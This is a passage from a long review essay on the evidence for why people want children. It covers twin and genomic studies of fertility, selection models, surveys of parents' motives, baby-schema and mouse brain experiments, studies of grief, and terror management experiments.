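Genes could affect family size without affecting anyone's wish for children. Kohler and Rodgers mention that good looks may bring early offers of marriage. Hobcraft suggests a taste for risk, which goes with early sex and careless contraception. If a woman who took such risks and a woman who adored babies each had four children, they would look the same in a twin study that counted only births. Wachter (2003), in *Biodemography of Fertility and Family Formation*, quotes Rutter's view that the heritability of fertility is "completely uninformative with respect to causal mechanisms".

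Briley and colleagues looked for the mechanisms by measuring other traits in 2,606 pairs of twins. Heritability of the number of children was 0.28 in the United States and 0.47 in an all-female British sample. None of this heritability remained in either country after they allowed for personality, cognitive ability, education and the ages at which people first married and had a child. Most of the genetic influence was associated with marrying or having a first child early. Agreeable people tended to have more children for genetic reasons, and conscientious people fewer.

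The study didn't measure how much people wanted children, so this result doesn't rule out an inherited wish for them. People who badly want children may marry and start having them sooner, in which case the figures for timing would include the effect of the wish. The calculation is also somewhat circular. Briley and colleagues entered childless Americans over 50 as if they had become parents at 50, a common practice, and used 45 as the upper limit in Britain. Age at first birth therefore already reflected who had no children, so it is no surprise that it predicted family size well.

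*Biodemographic Modeling of the Links Between Fertility Motivation and Fertility Outcomes* (Miller, Bard and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to isolating the wish to have children. It used an American survey of people born between 1957 and 1964, who answered questions about children between 1979 and 1982, when most were in their teens or early twenties. The study compared their answers with how many children they had by 2002. Genetic differences affected how many children people wanted, and through that, how many they had. A separate set of genes may have affected the number they had through attitudes to men's and women's roles.

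Unlike the earlier studies, this one asked people how many children they wanted before most of them had a family. The answers help explain why one teenager hoped for four and another for two, but do much less to explain why nearly all of them hoped for some. Miller and colleagues also found no genetic influence on *when* people intended to have children, which seems to conflict with the Danish result for age at first attempt. Both findings could be right, because intentions at 18 and attempts at 28 are different things. However, the survey was not designed as a twin study, and Hobcraft had earlier complained that researchers using it could not be sure how some of the participants were related.

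### Childless brothers and sisters

Childlessness should be better evidence about the desire for children than family size is, because someone who does not want children can now easily have none. Verweij, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, studied 9,942 Swedish twins born between 1911 and 1958. About 13% of the women and 14% of the men had no children. The twin method gave a heritability of 47% for an underlying tendency towards childlessness, which the model assumes everyone has to some degree. A second method, which used the twins' measured DNA instead of assuming that fraternal twins share exactly half, gave 59% for women and 56% for men.

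A childless woman's twin brother was no more likely than average to be childless. The correlation between opposite-sex twins was −0.06, compared with 0.28 between fraternal sisters and 0.17 between fraternal brothers. If genes affected childlessness mainly through a general wish for children, the correlation between opposite-sex twins should also have been positive. Verweij and colleagues conclude that different genes influence childlessness in men and women.

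That is fairly good evidence that differences in a wish for children shared by both sexes are not the main source of heritable childlessness. The wish could still have different genetic roots in each sex, or matter more for one than the other. But there are also more ordinary explanations. Endometriosis and poor sperm quality are partly heritable, and each can cause childlessness in only one sex. More schooling is also associated with childlessness in women and parenthood in men, at least among the Finnish twins Mills and Tropf describe. The Swedish records do not distinguish people who never wanted a child from people who tried and failed to have one.

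Researchers search the whole genome for stretches of DNA that differ between people with more and fewer children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes one search of 343,072 people that found three main stretches, and a later one of 785,604 people that found 43. Many of the 43 are associated with age at puberty or menopause, sex hormones, endometriosis, or age at first birth. Most of these traits concern the body's ability to have children, and none measures the desire for them.

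Researchers can add up many such small effects into a polygenic score, a single number for each person. Verweij and colleagues used a score for late first birth in the Swedish sample. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.25 times the odds of being childless, while men showed no such effect. *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research* distinguishes behavioural scores like this one from scores based on infertility. But even a behavioural score combines the wish for a child with other causes of delay, such as a long education or difficulty finding a partner.

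### Selection after contraception

Contraception may now be making the wish for children matter more to how many children people have. Because couples can choose, a couple who long for a big family might have four children and a couple who dread one might have none. If the difference between them is partly genetic, the next generation will contain more people who take after the first couple.

The breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers use to predict how quickly a herd will change, gives the size of the effect:

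*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, and the average of their whole generation. When the trait is the number of children, *S* equals the variance divided by the mean. Suppose people have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Then *S* is 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94. Adults asked how many children they have would answer 1.6 on average, but children asked how many their parents had would answer about 2.54, because large families contain more children to ask.

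If heritability is 0.2, *R* is 0.2 × 0.94, or about 0.19 children per generation. The average would rise from 1.6 to 1.79 in one generation if nothing else changed. If variance and heritability stayed the same, it would reach 2.11 after three generations, or about ninety years, which is just enough to replace the population.

This calculation predicts more births, but not necessarily a stronger wish for children. Selection would favour any inherited trait that raises the number of births, including agreeableness and a tendency to marry early or to forget to take the pill. Judging by twin studies, the wish for children is probably one of many such traits.

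*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds heritable fertility to the United Nations' population projections, which otherwise assume that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term average. With a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years, world fertility in the model starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, instead of 1.82, according to the summary in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*

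The calculation is sound, but it requires heritability to persist and culture not to push fertility down. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* finds the forecast highly plausible but calls its assumptions strong. If the Danish results are right, heritability can go from zero to 0.40 and back within a few decades. An earlier paper by Collins and Oliver Richards, which First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes, took a then-recent rise in rich countries' fertility as the beginning of the rebound, but the rise did not last. A few decades that go against the forecast can't refute a theory about change over generations, but they show how easily other causes can outweigh a gain of 0.19.

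Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled how inheritance and culture together affect family size. In their models, as Colleran explains, children take preferences for large or small families from their parents, but may also copy a way of life from other people. At the start, 80% of the population prefers small families. If children reliably take after their parents, large families eventually predominate. Low fertility can last only if people keep inventing new ways of life that encourage small families, for each generation to copy. People have invented many in the past two centuries, but nobody knows whether they will continue to do so.

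In *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg and colleagues (2022) deny that inheritance guarantees growth. They point out that birth rates are falling even in groups known for large families, and in some have already dropped below replacement. They also argue that children don't always follow their parents in having large families. To invent an example, suppose 100 women have three children each, and half of the 300 children are girls. If only 60% of those 150 daughters have large families themselves, there will be 90 such women in the next generation. The group will shrink unless enough daughters from small families have large ones.

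This seems to contradict the breeder's equation because the two calculations treat the other 60 daughters differently. In the breeder's equation, they still carry genes that favour large families and can pass them on. In the simple model that Arenberg and colleagues use, only a woman's own family size matters, not her mother's. The first describes genes better, while the second is better suited to habits or beliefs that people can drop entirely. A co-author of the Collins and Page forecast, replying on Overcoming Bias, described heritability as a force acting against the decline and accepted that whether fertility will climb back above replacement is a fair question.

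### Hanson's prediction about descendants

Robin Hanson takes the argument much further in *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021). He predicts that selection will eventually produce descendants, whether biological or artificial, who "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants".

Hanson starts from the premise that selection favours creatures that behave, in the environments where they evolved, as if they had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants. Habits and appetites can produce this behaviour while conditions stay the same. When conditions vary a lot, a creature that knows it wants descendants can work out new ways to have them. Hanson therefore thinks such creatures will outbreed the rest. If a mob or a government controls who may reproduce, these creatures will learn to win its favour so they can have more descendants.

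Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and something might one day satisfy their love of babies without any babies. A person who wanted descendants for their own sake would not accept that substitute. If Hanson is right, people like the women Shoshannah Tekofsky described, who plan their lives around having children, should become more common.

Selection can only act on differences that already exist. If people who adore babies have as many children as people who want descendants in the abstract, selection won't favour the second group over the first. A stronger love of babies, a stricter religion or a dislike of contraception might raise births for many generations before an abstract desire for descendants gave anyone an advantage. One reader of Hanson's essay also objected that human culture has varied far more widely, and changed far faster, than genes can explain.

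Hanson thinks there may be ways out. Some societies might be arranged so that having the most descendants also served other values, though he doubts this would last. A strong world government could stop or slow the changes that drive selection, but he fears that a civilisation that did this would slowly rot.

Hanson concedes that most of what Symons, Tooby and Cosmides claimed is true of people alive now. He says we have "a big mess of opaque habits and desires" that we understand poorly, and that we have not abstracted our values very far. He also accepts that someone may decide not to care much about winning the evolutionary contest, but says that people with such tendencies will make up a shrinking part of the future. That is a reason to want descendants only if one already cares what the future is like.

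## What people say when asked why they want children

Most twin and genetic studies count births, so researchers have also asked people directly about their motives. In the largest early attempt, the Value of Children study of the 1970s, researchers interviewed more than 20,000 married people. Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca (2017), in *Çocuğun Değeri ve Aile Değişimi*, the Turkish version of a 2005 article, list national samples from Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey and the United States, and a group of women in Munich. Hoffman, in *Cross-National Value of Children Study*, says the study aimed to find out why people want children, including which needs children satisfy and what they cost.

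The researchers started from a 1973 scheme by the psychologists Lois and Martin Hoffman, which lists nine needs that children can meet, including affection, fun, adult status and economic help. Another of the nine is an expansion of the self, which includes a sense of immortality, so the original scheme already included the desire to live on through descendants.

But the most common answer in Turkey fits none of the six desires. In 1975, interviewers there asked 2,305 married people, in couples where the wife was under 40, about the advantages of having children. About 55% mentioned some kind of help, and 37% mentioned help in old age. A farmer may want a son because he expects to grow old and expects sons to look after their fathers, without longing for a baby or caring about continuing his family line.

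Sexual desire is missing from the answers for a different reason. The interviewers wanted to know why people want children, so a couple whose third child was an accident would have to give some other reason for having it.

### Love, fun and company

About 36% of the Turkish sample mentioned companionship, love or fun. Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca compared the mothers of 1975 with mothers of about the same age in 2003. The table shows the average importance, on a scale from 1 to 3, that each group attached to some reasons for wanting a child.

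| Reason | 1975 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of watching children grow | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| Fun of having young children around | 2.02 | 2.94 |
| Someone to love and care for | 1.95 | 2.64 |
| Carrying on the family name | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| Help in old age | 2.07 | 1.84 |
| Having a boy | 1.94 | 1.60 |
| Economic help for the family | 1.79 | 1.46 |

The two groups don't match perfectly, because the 1975 sample represented the whole country, while the women interviewed in 2003 came from Istanbul and villages in two regions. The later interviews also used a five-point scale, which Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca converted to three points. The conversion might have shifted all the ratings, but it wouldn't easily explain why the ratings for love and fun rose while those for economic help fell.

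In 2003 the researchers also questioned grandmothers and teenagers. Every group, rich or poor, rated love and pleasure above 4 out of 5. Ratings of practical help varied much more, from 1.5 among better-off young mothers in Istanbul to 3.6 among village grandmothers. This is roughly what we would expect if nearly everyone is disposed to love children, while the need for their labour depends on where people live. We would also expect it if nearly everyone knows which answer is socially acceptable, since few mothers would tell a student who came to their home with a questionnaire that they did not enjoy watching their children grow up.

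Most of these women already had children, so their answers are better evidence of a desire to care for a child they already have than of a wish for children before having any. The rise since 1975 probably doesn't mean that mothers came to love their children more, since a woman who expects to depend on her sons may not think of love as the reason to have another child.

Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca also explain why affection does not lead to large families. Each extra child adds more help with work or more support in the parents' old age, but one or two children may provide all the love a parent needs. In the original study, people who valued children for economic reasons tended to have more of them, while those who valued them for love did not. Turkish mothers in 1975 wanted an average of 3.1 children, and the younger mothers surveyed in 2003 wanted 2.3. Over the same period, the share who expected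 money from a grown child fell from more than three-quarters to less than a third. This fits Hobcraft's suggestion that one child may be enough to satisfy a need to nurture, although schooling and city life in Turkey also changed during those years.

### A sudden longing for a baby

Some people describe a longing for a child that is more urgent than a list of advantages. In a 2007 article, the Finnish researcher Anna Rotkirch argued that this longing was becoming a more important reason for having children. Bryan Caplan discussed figures from the article at Econlib (2010). When researchers asked 1,560 Finns whether they had felt a strong wish for a child of their own, more than two-thirds of women in their twenties said yes, compared with fewer than half of the men. Among people in their thirties, 14% of women and 30% of men had never felt it. Women were more than three times as likely as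 men to feel it often.

Caplan concluded that women don't want more children than men do but want them more strongly, and guessed that most men would give up having children if paid enough. The survey gives some support to the first idea but none to the second, because nobody offered the men money. A man who has longed for a child only twice might still refuse any sum. In a later analysis focused on men, *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues (2011) found that both sexes typically reported an intense longing at least once or a few times in their lives.

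In *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, Brase and Brase (2012) set out three possible explanations of "baby fever". It might be an offshoot of sexual desire and the urge to nurture, which resembles Foster's theory, something people learn from their culture, or an evolved emotion that helps them time their births. The Brases asked students, and then a wider sample online, how often they wanted a baby and what made the feeling stronger or weaker. Three things affected it: pleasant contact with babies, such as cuddling them; unpleasant contact, such as crying and dirty nappies; and the sacrifices a baby would require in money, career and social life.

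Women reported the desire more often than men. Gary Brase told Live Science that it became less frequent in women as they aged and had children, while in men it tended to become more frequent. In the Finnish figures it seems to rise with age in both sexes. This is consistent with Brase's account because the Finns reported whether they had *ever* felt the longing, and more people will have felt it at least once by 35 than by 25.

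The counselling website GoodTherapy reports that the desire for a baby differed from the desire for sex in both men and women. This is useful evidence against the view that people want only sex and have babies as a result. GoodTherapy also says that baby fever is unrelated to cultural expectations, but a questionnaire can't establish that, because everyone who fills it in grew up among other people's expectations. We also can't use these answers to choose between Foster's theory and an evolved emotion for timing births, because cuddling a baby could set off the desire under either explanation.

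Finnish surveys also asked people when they first felt the longing. Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, reports that most recalled it starting when they were already trying for a baby, in their youth, or in no particular situation. About one in seven first felt it when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a child. If a woman's longing began after she had decided to have a child and stopped using contraception, it can't be why she did so, though it might keep her trying through a year without conceiving.

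Far fewer Finns reported ever having felt baby fever in 2023 than in 2007, although the situations that first set it off were much the same. Genes can't have changed much in sixteen years, so how common this longing is must depend heavily on people's circumstances, though they may still inherit a readiness to feel it. When births fall, people have fewer friends with babies, and those who never try to conceive miss one of the usual triggers. Rotkirch knows of no research on how much contact people in cities now have with babies, so it's hard to tell whether this explains the decline.

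### The family name and the family line

In the Turkish interviews of 1975, only 8% of women and 14% of men mentioned the family name or line when asked about the advantages of children. Both sexes mentioned help in old age far more often. Later in the interview, people saw a list of twelve reasons for having another child and chose the most important. This time the family name was the most common choice among men, with 22% choosing it and 14% choosing help in old age. Among women, 6% chose the family name and 22% chose help in old age.

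The two questions differed, since one asked about children in general and the other about having one more child. Even so, the first question alone would suggest that Turkish men cared much more about support in old age than about continuing the family line, and the second alone would suggest the opposite. Perhaps the family name was so obviously important that few men thought to mention it, or perhaps they recognised it on the list as a respectable answer but had seldom thought about it before.

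Women's low score is not good evidence that they cared less about descendants. In Turkey the family name passed through sons and was usually the husband's. A woman who wanted great-grandchildren had no particular reason to care about their surname, and the list included no other way to express a wish for a continuing line.

The wish to carry on the family name also varied with social class. On the five-point scale used in 2003, better-off young mothers in Istanbul rated it 1.8, while young mothers in the villages rated it 3.6 and village grandmothers 4.2. The average for young mothers was close to the 1975 figure, but it combines women who cared a lot with women who hardly cared. The preference for sons weakened more clearly. When interviewers made women choose, 75% preferred a boy in 1975, whereas 59% of the young city mothers preferred a girl in 2003. If people inherited a wish to continue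 their line, its connection with sons and surnames must come largely from custom.

Sex and Psychology's *The 15 Factors That Motivate People to Procreate* summarises a different questionnaire, which grouped people's reasons into fifteen themes and treated descendants and the family name separately. Descendants, with reasons such as "To continue my family", was the second most popular theme, while the family name came eighth. This suggests that the Turkish list missed some people who wanted descendants but didn't care about a surname.

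Even "to continue my family" is ambiguous. It could mean that someone wants a line that lasts for centuries, or just that they want there to still be children at family gatherings. To separate the two, a researcher could ask people how much they would still want a child if they knew the child would never have children. Anyone who mainly wanted a lasting line would see little point in having a child in that case.

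### Leaving something of oneself

Very few Turks said they wanted to live on through their children. About 3% mentioned living through children, a category that could include a father who wants his son to have the career he missed. The figure was under 1% among men with no schooling and 10% among the few who had attended university. In the newer questionnaire, "extension of self" ranked fifth of the fifteen themes. It included wanting someone to inherit one's knowledge and wanting to create people who are "pieces of me". People seldom mention this desire unprompted, but a fair number agree with it when they read it on a list.

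Aarssen and Altman tested whether a wish for a legacy competes with a wish for children, as their theory of a legacy drive predicts. They emailed students and staff at Queen's University in Canada and received answers from 764 women and about 350 men. Each person stated how many biological children they would like to have, or would have liked, and rated five life goals from 1 to 5. The goals were wealth, a rewarding career, fame, new ideas or discoveries, and inspiring others with their religious beliefs.

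Men wanted 2.20 children on average and women 2.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women who cared more about new ideas wanted slightly fewer children (a correlation of −0.16). The correlation was −0.10 for fame and −0.07 for a career, though the one for a career was not quite statistically significant. Women who wanted to inspire others with their religion wanted more children (0.17). Among men, none of the goals was clearly related to the number of children they wanted.

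These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.16 means that interest in new ideas accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how many children women wanted. The survey included half as many men as women, so it was more likely to miss a weak relationship among men. In a standard test for comparing two correlations, the difference between the sexes is clear for religion and barely statistically significant for new ideas, but the difference for fame could well be due to chance.

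The bigger problem is that nobody asked about legacy. A chemist may want to make discoveries because she enjoys chemistry, and want only one child because she expects to do most of the childcare. Her answers would look the same as those of a woman whose desire for a legacy competed with motherhood. The results for men suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. Men cared more than women about fame and discoveries, yet wanted just as many children, as we would expect if they thought children would interfere less with their careers. Aarssen and Altman themselves mention that mothers lose wages with each child.

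They also noticed that the women wanted 2.24 children while Canadian women were having about 1.6. They suggest that young women learn that they should want about two, and that their drives for legacy and leisure later outweigh this. If so, the number people give in a survey may be partly learned, which makes it a poor measure of how much they want children. This may also help explain why men and women give such similar numbers but differ so much in how often they long for a baby.

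### A child with one's own genes

Most couples at fertility clinics try first with their own eggs and sperm, and consider a donor or adoption only if that fails. They commonly say they want a child who looks like them, expect to bond more easily with a genetic child, or want to make a child together. This is decent evidence that many people prefer a genetic child, although adoption can also be slow and uncertain, and a woman who adopts misses out on pregnancy.

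None of these reasons amounts to a desire to spread one's genes. Couples who want a child with his chin and her hair usually stop after one or two, and rarely think of donating any embryos left over from IVF as a way to have more descendants. They want a genetic link to the child they will bring up.

Men who agree to use donor sperm show that the wish for a child can outweigh the wish for a genetic link to that child. But a man may agree mainly for his partner's sake, since she can still be the genetic mother and carry the baby.

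### Reasons for having none

Recent research on people who don't want children has often used social media. Rotkirch describes Chinese studies of "fertility anxiety", which includes fear of pregnancy and birth, and worry about losing one's looks or identity or lacking help. She also describes a 2025 analysis by Woodthorpe and Gray of TikTok videos labelled "childfree". The main themes were that parenthood no longer seemed attractive, that pregnancy and labour harm the body, that children take up free time, and that the speaker felt no urge to have children.

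The last theme is the most informative, because people can have any of the other complaints and still want a child. If everyone had inherited a strong wish for a child, sincere statements of this kind should be rare. We can't tell from the videos how common such statements are, because people who use the label have already made up their minds and want others to hear about it.

People have complained about the burdens of having children for a long time. In Turkey in 1975, when parents chose the main reason against having another child, the most common choice was money, picked by 30% of women and 24% of men. Others chose worry about children getting sick or the difficulty of giving every child enough attention. But most of those parents were deciding whether to have another child, while the people in the videos were rejecting parenthood altogether.

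Rotkirch finds both feelings in a 2024 song by the British singer Charli XCX, who visits friends with a new baby, worries that she is missing something, and wonders whether a child would take away her freedom. In an interview about the song, Charli XCX attributed the idea that motherhood might be her purpose to "biological and social programming". Her answer combines two of the theories that researchers are trying to separate. Many people have now heard of the biological clock and the maternal instinct, so those who explain their feelings in these terms may be repeating a theory they have read about.

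### When the wish comes before the reason

Instinct, the most popular theme in the fifteen-theme questionnaire, has the same problem. It included "Because I felt the instinct to have children" and wanting to be a mother or father. We learn little from either answer except that the person wanted children. People who choose these answers may be the most honest, since they don't claim to know where the wish came from. But we can't tell from their answers whether it came from an evolved longing for children, love of babies they had already met, or hearing throughout childhood that everyone becomes a parent one day.

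People can also give reasons for a wish they don't have. The Turkish interviewers asked everyone to rank a list of reasons for wanting another child, and even parents who wanted no more did so. Some of these parents were presumably reporting why people in general have children, or why they had wanted the ones they already had. Parents also have a strong incentive to remember good reasons for a decision that they can't reverse and that has taken up much of their adult lives.

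Researchers can therefore learn more by asking people before they have children and then seeing what they do. Miller and colleagues did this with the number of children that young Americans wanted, and researchers could do the same with people's reasons for wanting children. A woman who says at 20 that she wants to continue her family should later press her own children to have children, or at least mind a great deal if they have none. If she is happy with two childless sons who visit every Sunday, she probably wanted company more than descendants.

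## Experiments on infant cues, grief and reminders of death

Questionnaires can only detect motives that people know about and will admit to. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as the shape of a baby's forehead or what people have just been thinking about, and see whether people's feelings about children change.

### What a baby's face does to adults

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that a set of features he called the baby schema makes adults want to look after infants. These features include a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, and a small nose and mouth. According to the review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, he arrived at the idea by looking at pictures, without taking measurements. Later researchers measured 14 features in photographs of infants. People tended to find a baby cuter if it had large eyes and pupils, a large forehead,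 and otherwise short and narrow features.

But a cute baby might also have a sweeter expression or healthier skin, so Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of real infants. They changed the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth to make a more babyish and a less babyish version of each child. The 122 students who saw the pictures found the more babyish versions cuter and felt more motivated to care for them.

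In a second experiment, Glocker and colleagues scanned the brains of childless women as they looked at faces altered in this way. More babyish faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system that also responds when people expect food or money.

These results support Foster's theory of a need to nurture, because the women in the scanner responded even though they had never given birth. Hobcraft's alternative, that the urge begins with pregnancy, would not explain their response. However, a woman may be happy to look after the baby in a photograph without wanting to have one herself, and neither experiment tested for a desire to have children.

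Results from other brain scans are less consistent. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions* compared childless women's responses to happy babies and happy adults, and found no difference in the reward regions that respond when mothers see their own infants. Perhaps the women found happy adults about as exciting as happy babies.

For *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (2018), Bos, Spencer and Montoya gave 23 childless women oxytocin on one occasion and a placebo on another. Infant faces activated reward regions, and the response was related to how much the women said they wanted to care for infants. Oxytocin weakened this response. Bos and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the hormone helps virgin mice learn to respond to pups' calls. With only 23 women, neither result is very secure, but the second is a reason not to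 assume that a hormone has the same effect in women as in mice.

### How mice switch from killing pups to caring for them

Researchers have come close to switching the love of babies on and off in mice, though nobody can do this in people. Virgin male mice typically attack pups, while virgin females typically care for them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard identified cells that became active when mice of either sex cared for pups. The cells are in the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain, and they make a signalling chemical called galanin.

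Wu and colleagues then tested whether these cells cause parental care. Destroying the galanin cells in this region made both males and females much worse at looking after pups. They also gave virgin males a gene that made the cells respond to light. When they turned the light on, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead. A different group of galanin cells in the same region became active during mating, so at least in mice, sex and parental care depend partly on different cells.

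Adult mice differ in how they respond to pups. Virgin males attack pups partly because of chemical signals detected by a special organ in the nose. Males born without this sense look after pups instead of attacking them. In the 1980s Frederick vom Saal found that males also stopped killing pups about three weeks after mating, roughly the length of a mouse pregnancy. Because of this timing, a male will usually spare his own pups without knowing that he fathered them.

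We can now describe most of the steps from cue to behaviour in a mouse. When a mouse smells and hears a pup, the mouse's sex, hormones and recent history determine whether these signals activate the brain cells for care or lead to an attack. If the care cells become active, the mouse grooms the pup. None of these steps requires the mouse to have a goal of having descendants, or even of having pups.

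The first steps are probably similar in people, though faces matter more to us than smells. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces*, reviewed brain studies of parents and non-parents of both sexes and concluded that a very extensive network of regions is involved in finding infants cute. But people have far more control over how they respond. A man who hears a baby crying on a train may feel a strong urge to comfort it, but he will usually leave that to its mother.

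Hormones also change in men who become fathers. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) measured testosterone in 624 men in their early twenties in Cebu, the Philippines, and again four and a half years later. Men who started with more testosterone were more likely to have a partner and a child by then. But the new fathers' levels had fallen by a median of 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, much more than those of men who were still single and childless. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had less testosterone than fathers who did none.

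Gettler and colleagues measured the same men twice, and their results show that the new fathers didn't simply have low testosterone to begin with. It's harder to tell whether childcare itself caused the fall. Living with a partner or losing sleep might have contributed, and men whose testosterone was already low may have been readier to help with the baby. If caring for a child makes men more inclined to keep doing it, that would help explain why a man who never wanted children can come to dote on his partner's daughter.

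The experiments on faces and mice are strong evidence for one of the six desires, the desire to care for a child who is present. They also show that this desire has little to do with descent. People find the same infant proportions appealing in other species. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) found this in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, when they showed children aged three to six altered pictures of humans, dogs and cats. Designers can also give these proportions to an AI avatar.

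### Grief at the death of a child

If parents value a child partly for the grandchildren it could give them, they should grieve more for a child with many reproductive years ahead than for one with few. Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989) tested this in *Human grief* by asking Canadian adults to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and to judge which death would cause a parent more grief. The study used ten ages, from one day to fifty years.

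Crawford and colleagues used a method devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone to turn these judgements into a score for each age. The scores for a newborn and a ten-year-old, for example, are far apart if nearly everyone thinks the ten-year-old's death is worse, and close together if people are evenly split.

They then compared the scores with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children that a person of a given age can still expect to have. This is the *v* that Goodman and colleagues used to estimate the long-term fitness of Swedish families. In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, reproductive value at age *x* is

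*v*(*x*) = Σ [*l*(*y*)/*l*(*x*)] *m*(*y*)

Here *l*(*y*) is the share of newborns who survive to age *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the average number of children that people have at that age. The sum runs over every age from *x* onwards. The formula divides by *l*(*x*) because someone aged *x* has already survived that long.

Reproductive value rises during childhood because some children die before they can reproduce. Suppose 60 of every 100 newborn girls reach 15, and the survivors have an average of five children. A newborn girl can then expect to have three children, while a 15-year-old can expect to have five. After 15, a woman's reproductive value falls as she has fewer childbearing years left.

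In a rich country almost every newborn survives, so reproductive value barely rises during childhood. If 99 of 100 girls reach 15 and have 1.7 children each, it goes from 1.68 at birth to 1.70 at 15. Small-scale societies are closer to the first example. Hewlett's *Vulnerable Lives* reports that infant mortality in these societies is often 10–20%, and that 25–60% of children die before adulthood.

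The Canadians expected grief to increase with the child's age until just before adolescence and then to decline. Eliezer Yudkowsky reports in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, on Read the Sequences, that the grief scores correlated at 0.64 with reproductive value in Canada and at 0.92 with that of the !Kung, whose births Howell recorded.

Yudkowsky argues that parents therefore do not love their children for the sake of reproduction, even subconsciously. If they were calculating how many grandchildren each child might produce, they would use the survival and birth rates of their own country, and their grief would match the Canadian curve better. It matches the forager curve instead, as we would expect if parental feeling evolved among people who lived like foragers and has changed little since. On this reading, parents are adaptation executers who care about their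 children for the children's own sake.

This argument doesn't rule out that parents might be estimating their children's prospects with an unconscious rule that suited foragers and is now out of date, since such a rule would give the same curve. The result does count against an estimate that people update as conditions change, which a person who planned for descendants would need. Somebody in Canada who wanted mainly to continue the family line should mind losing a 20-year-old at least as much as a 10-year-old, because the 20-year-old usually has nearly all of their children still to come.

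The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Each compares ten average scores with ten reproductive values, so the relevant sample is ten ages, not the 221 people Yudkowsky cites as one reason to call 0.92 strong evidence. With ten points, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.64, and 0.69 to 0.98 for 0.92. These ranges overlap, so chance could explain part of the better fit to the !Kung. Both curves are also smooth, with similar values at neighbouring ages, and two smooth curves can easily correlate by accident.

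Expected grief could rise and fall with a child's age in much the same way for simpler reasons, whether or not anyone is thinking of grandchildren. Parents get to know a child better as it grows, so losing a ten-year-old may seem worse than losing a newborn. The death of a 50-year-old may seem less tragic because that person has already had much of a life.

Some of the results don't fit the evolutionary account very well either. The correlations were higher for sons than for daughters, even though the !Kung figures came from women. Crawford and colleagues had also expected the link between grief and reproductive value to be stronger among people whose own reproductive value was lower, since they had fewer chances to have another child, but they didn't find this.

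The participants were imagining other people's grief, so their answers may reflect which deaths Canadians considered tragic more than how parents feel. Yudkowsky replies that imagined grief is the kind that matters, because the thought of losing a child makes a parent protect it. That is a good reply for a parent thinking about their own child, but it is less convincing for a student comparing two strangers.

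Studies of actual mourners avoid this problem but have others. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a Child Dies*, asked 263 bereaved parents to rate how intensely they and their families had grieved. Closer genetic relatives tended to grieve more, though they have usually also spent more time with the child. Andrews, Altman and colleagues (2021) studied 619 people who had sought help for grief. Older people brooded less on why their own child had died and more on the deaths of other young relatives. Andrews and colleagues suggest this might reflect how much a death reduces people's fitness, but the older parents had probably also lost older children, perhaps to illnesses that needed less explaining.

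The grief research therefore adds slightly to the evidence that parents love the particular child they have. It provides no evidence that they want to spread their genes, but it is too weak to rule out that they also want grandchildren.

### Do people want more children after thinking about death?

Terror management theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by seeing themselves as part of something meaningful that will outlast them. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed it from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. It resembles Aarssen and Altman's later account of the legacy drive, in which our ancestors found comfort in leaving something of themselves behind. If children provide this comfort, people who have just thought about their own death should want more children.

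Wisman and Goldenberg, in *From the Grave to the Cradle* (2005), tested this prediction in four experiments with students at the Free University of Amsterdam. The experiments had 76, 76, 127 and 80 participants, with an average age of about 21. Some students wrote about the emotions they felt when they thought about their own death, and about what they thought would happen to them when they died. The rest answered similar questions about watching television or going to the dentist.

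Everyone then filled in a mood questionnaire to create a delay, because terror management theorists think that reminders of death affect people's wishes mostly once they have stopped consciously thinking about death. The students next stated how many children they would like in their fantasy and in reality, from none to six. Wisman and Goldenberg averaged the two answers.

| Students | Wrote about television or the dentist | Wrote about their own death |
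|---|---|---|
| Men, first experiment | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| Men, second experiment | 2.13 | 2.87 |
| Men, third experiment | 1.91 | 2.85 |
| Women, first experiment | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Women, second experiment | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Women, third experiment | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| Women told that children harm careers | 2.75 | 2.38 |
| Women told that children don't harm careers | 2.05 | 2.75 |

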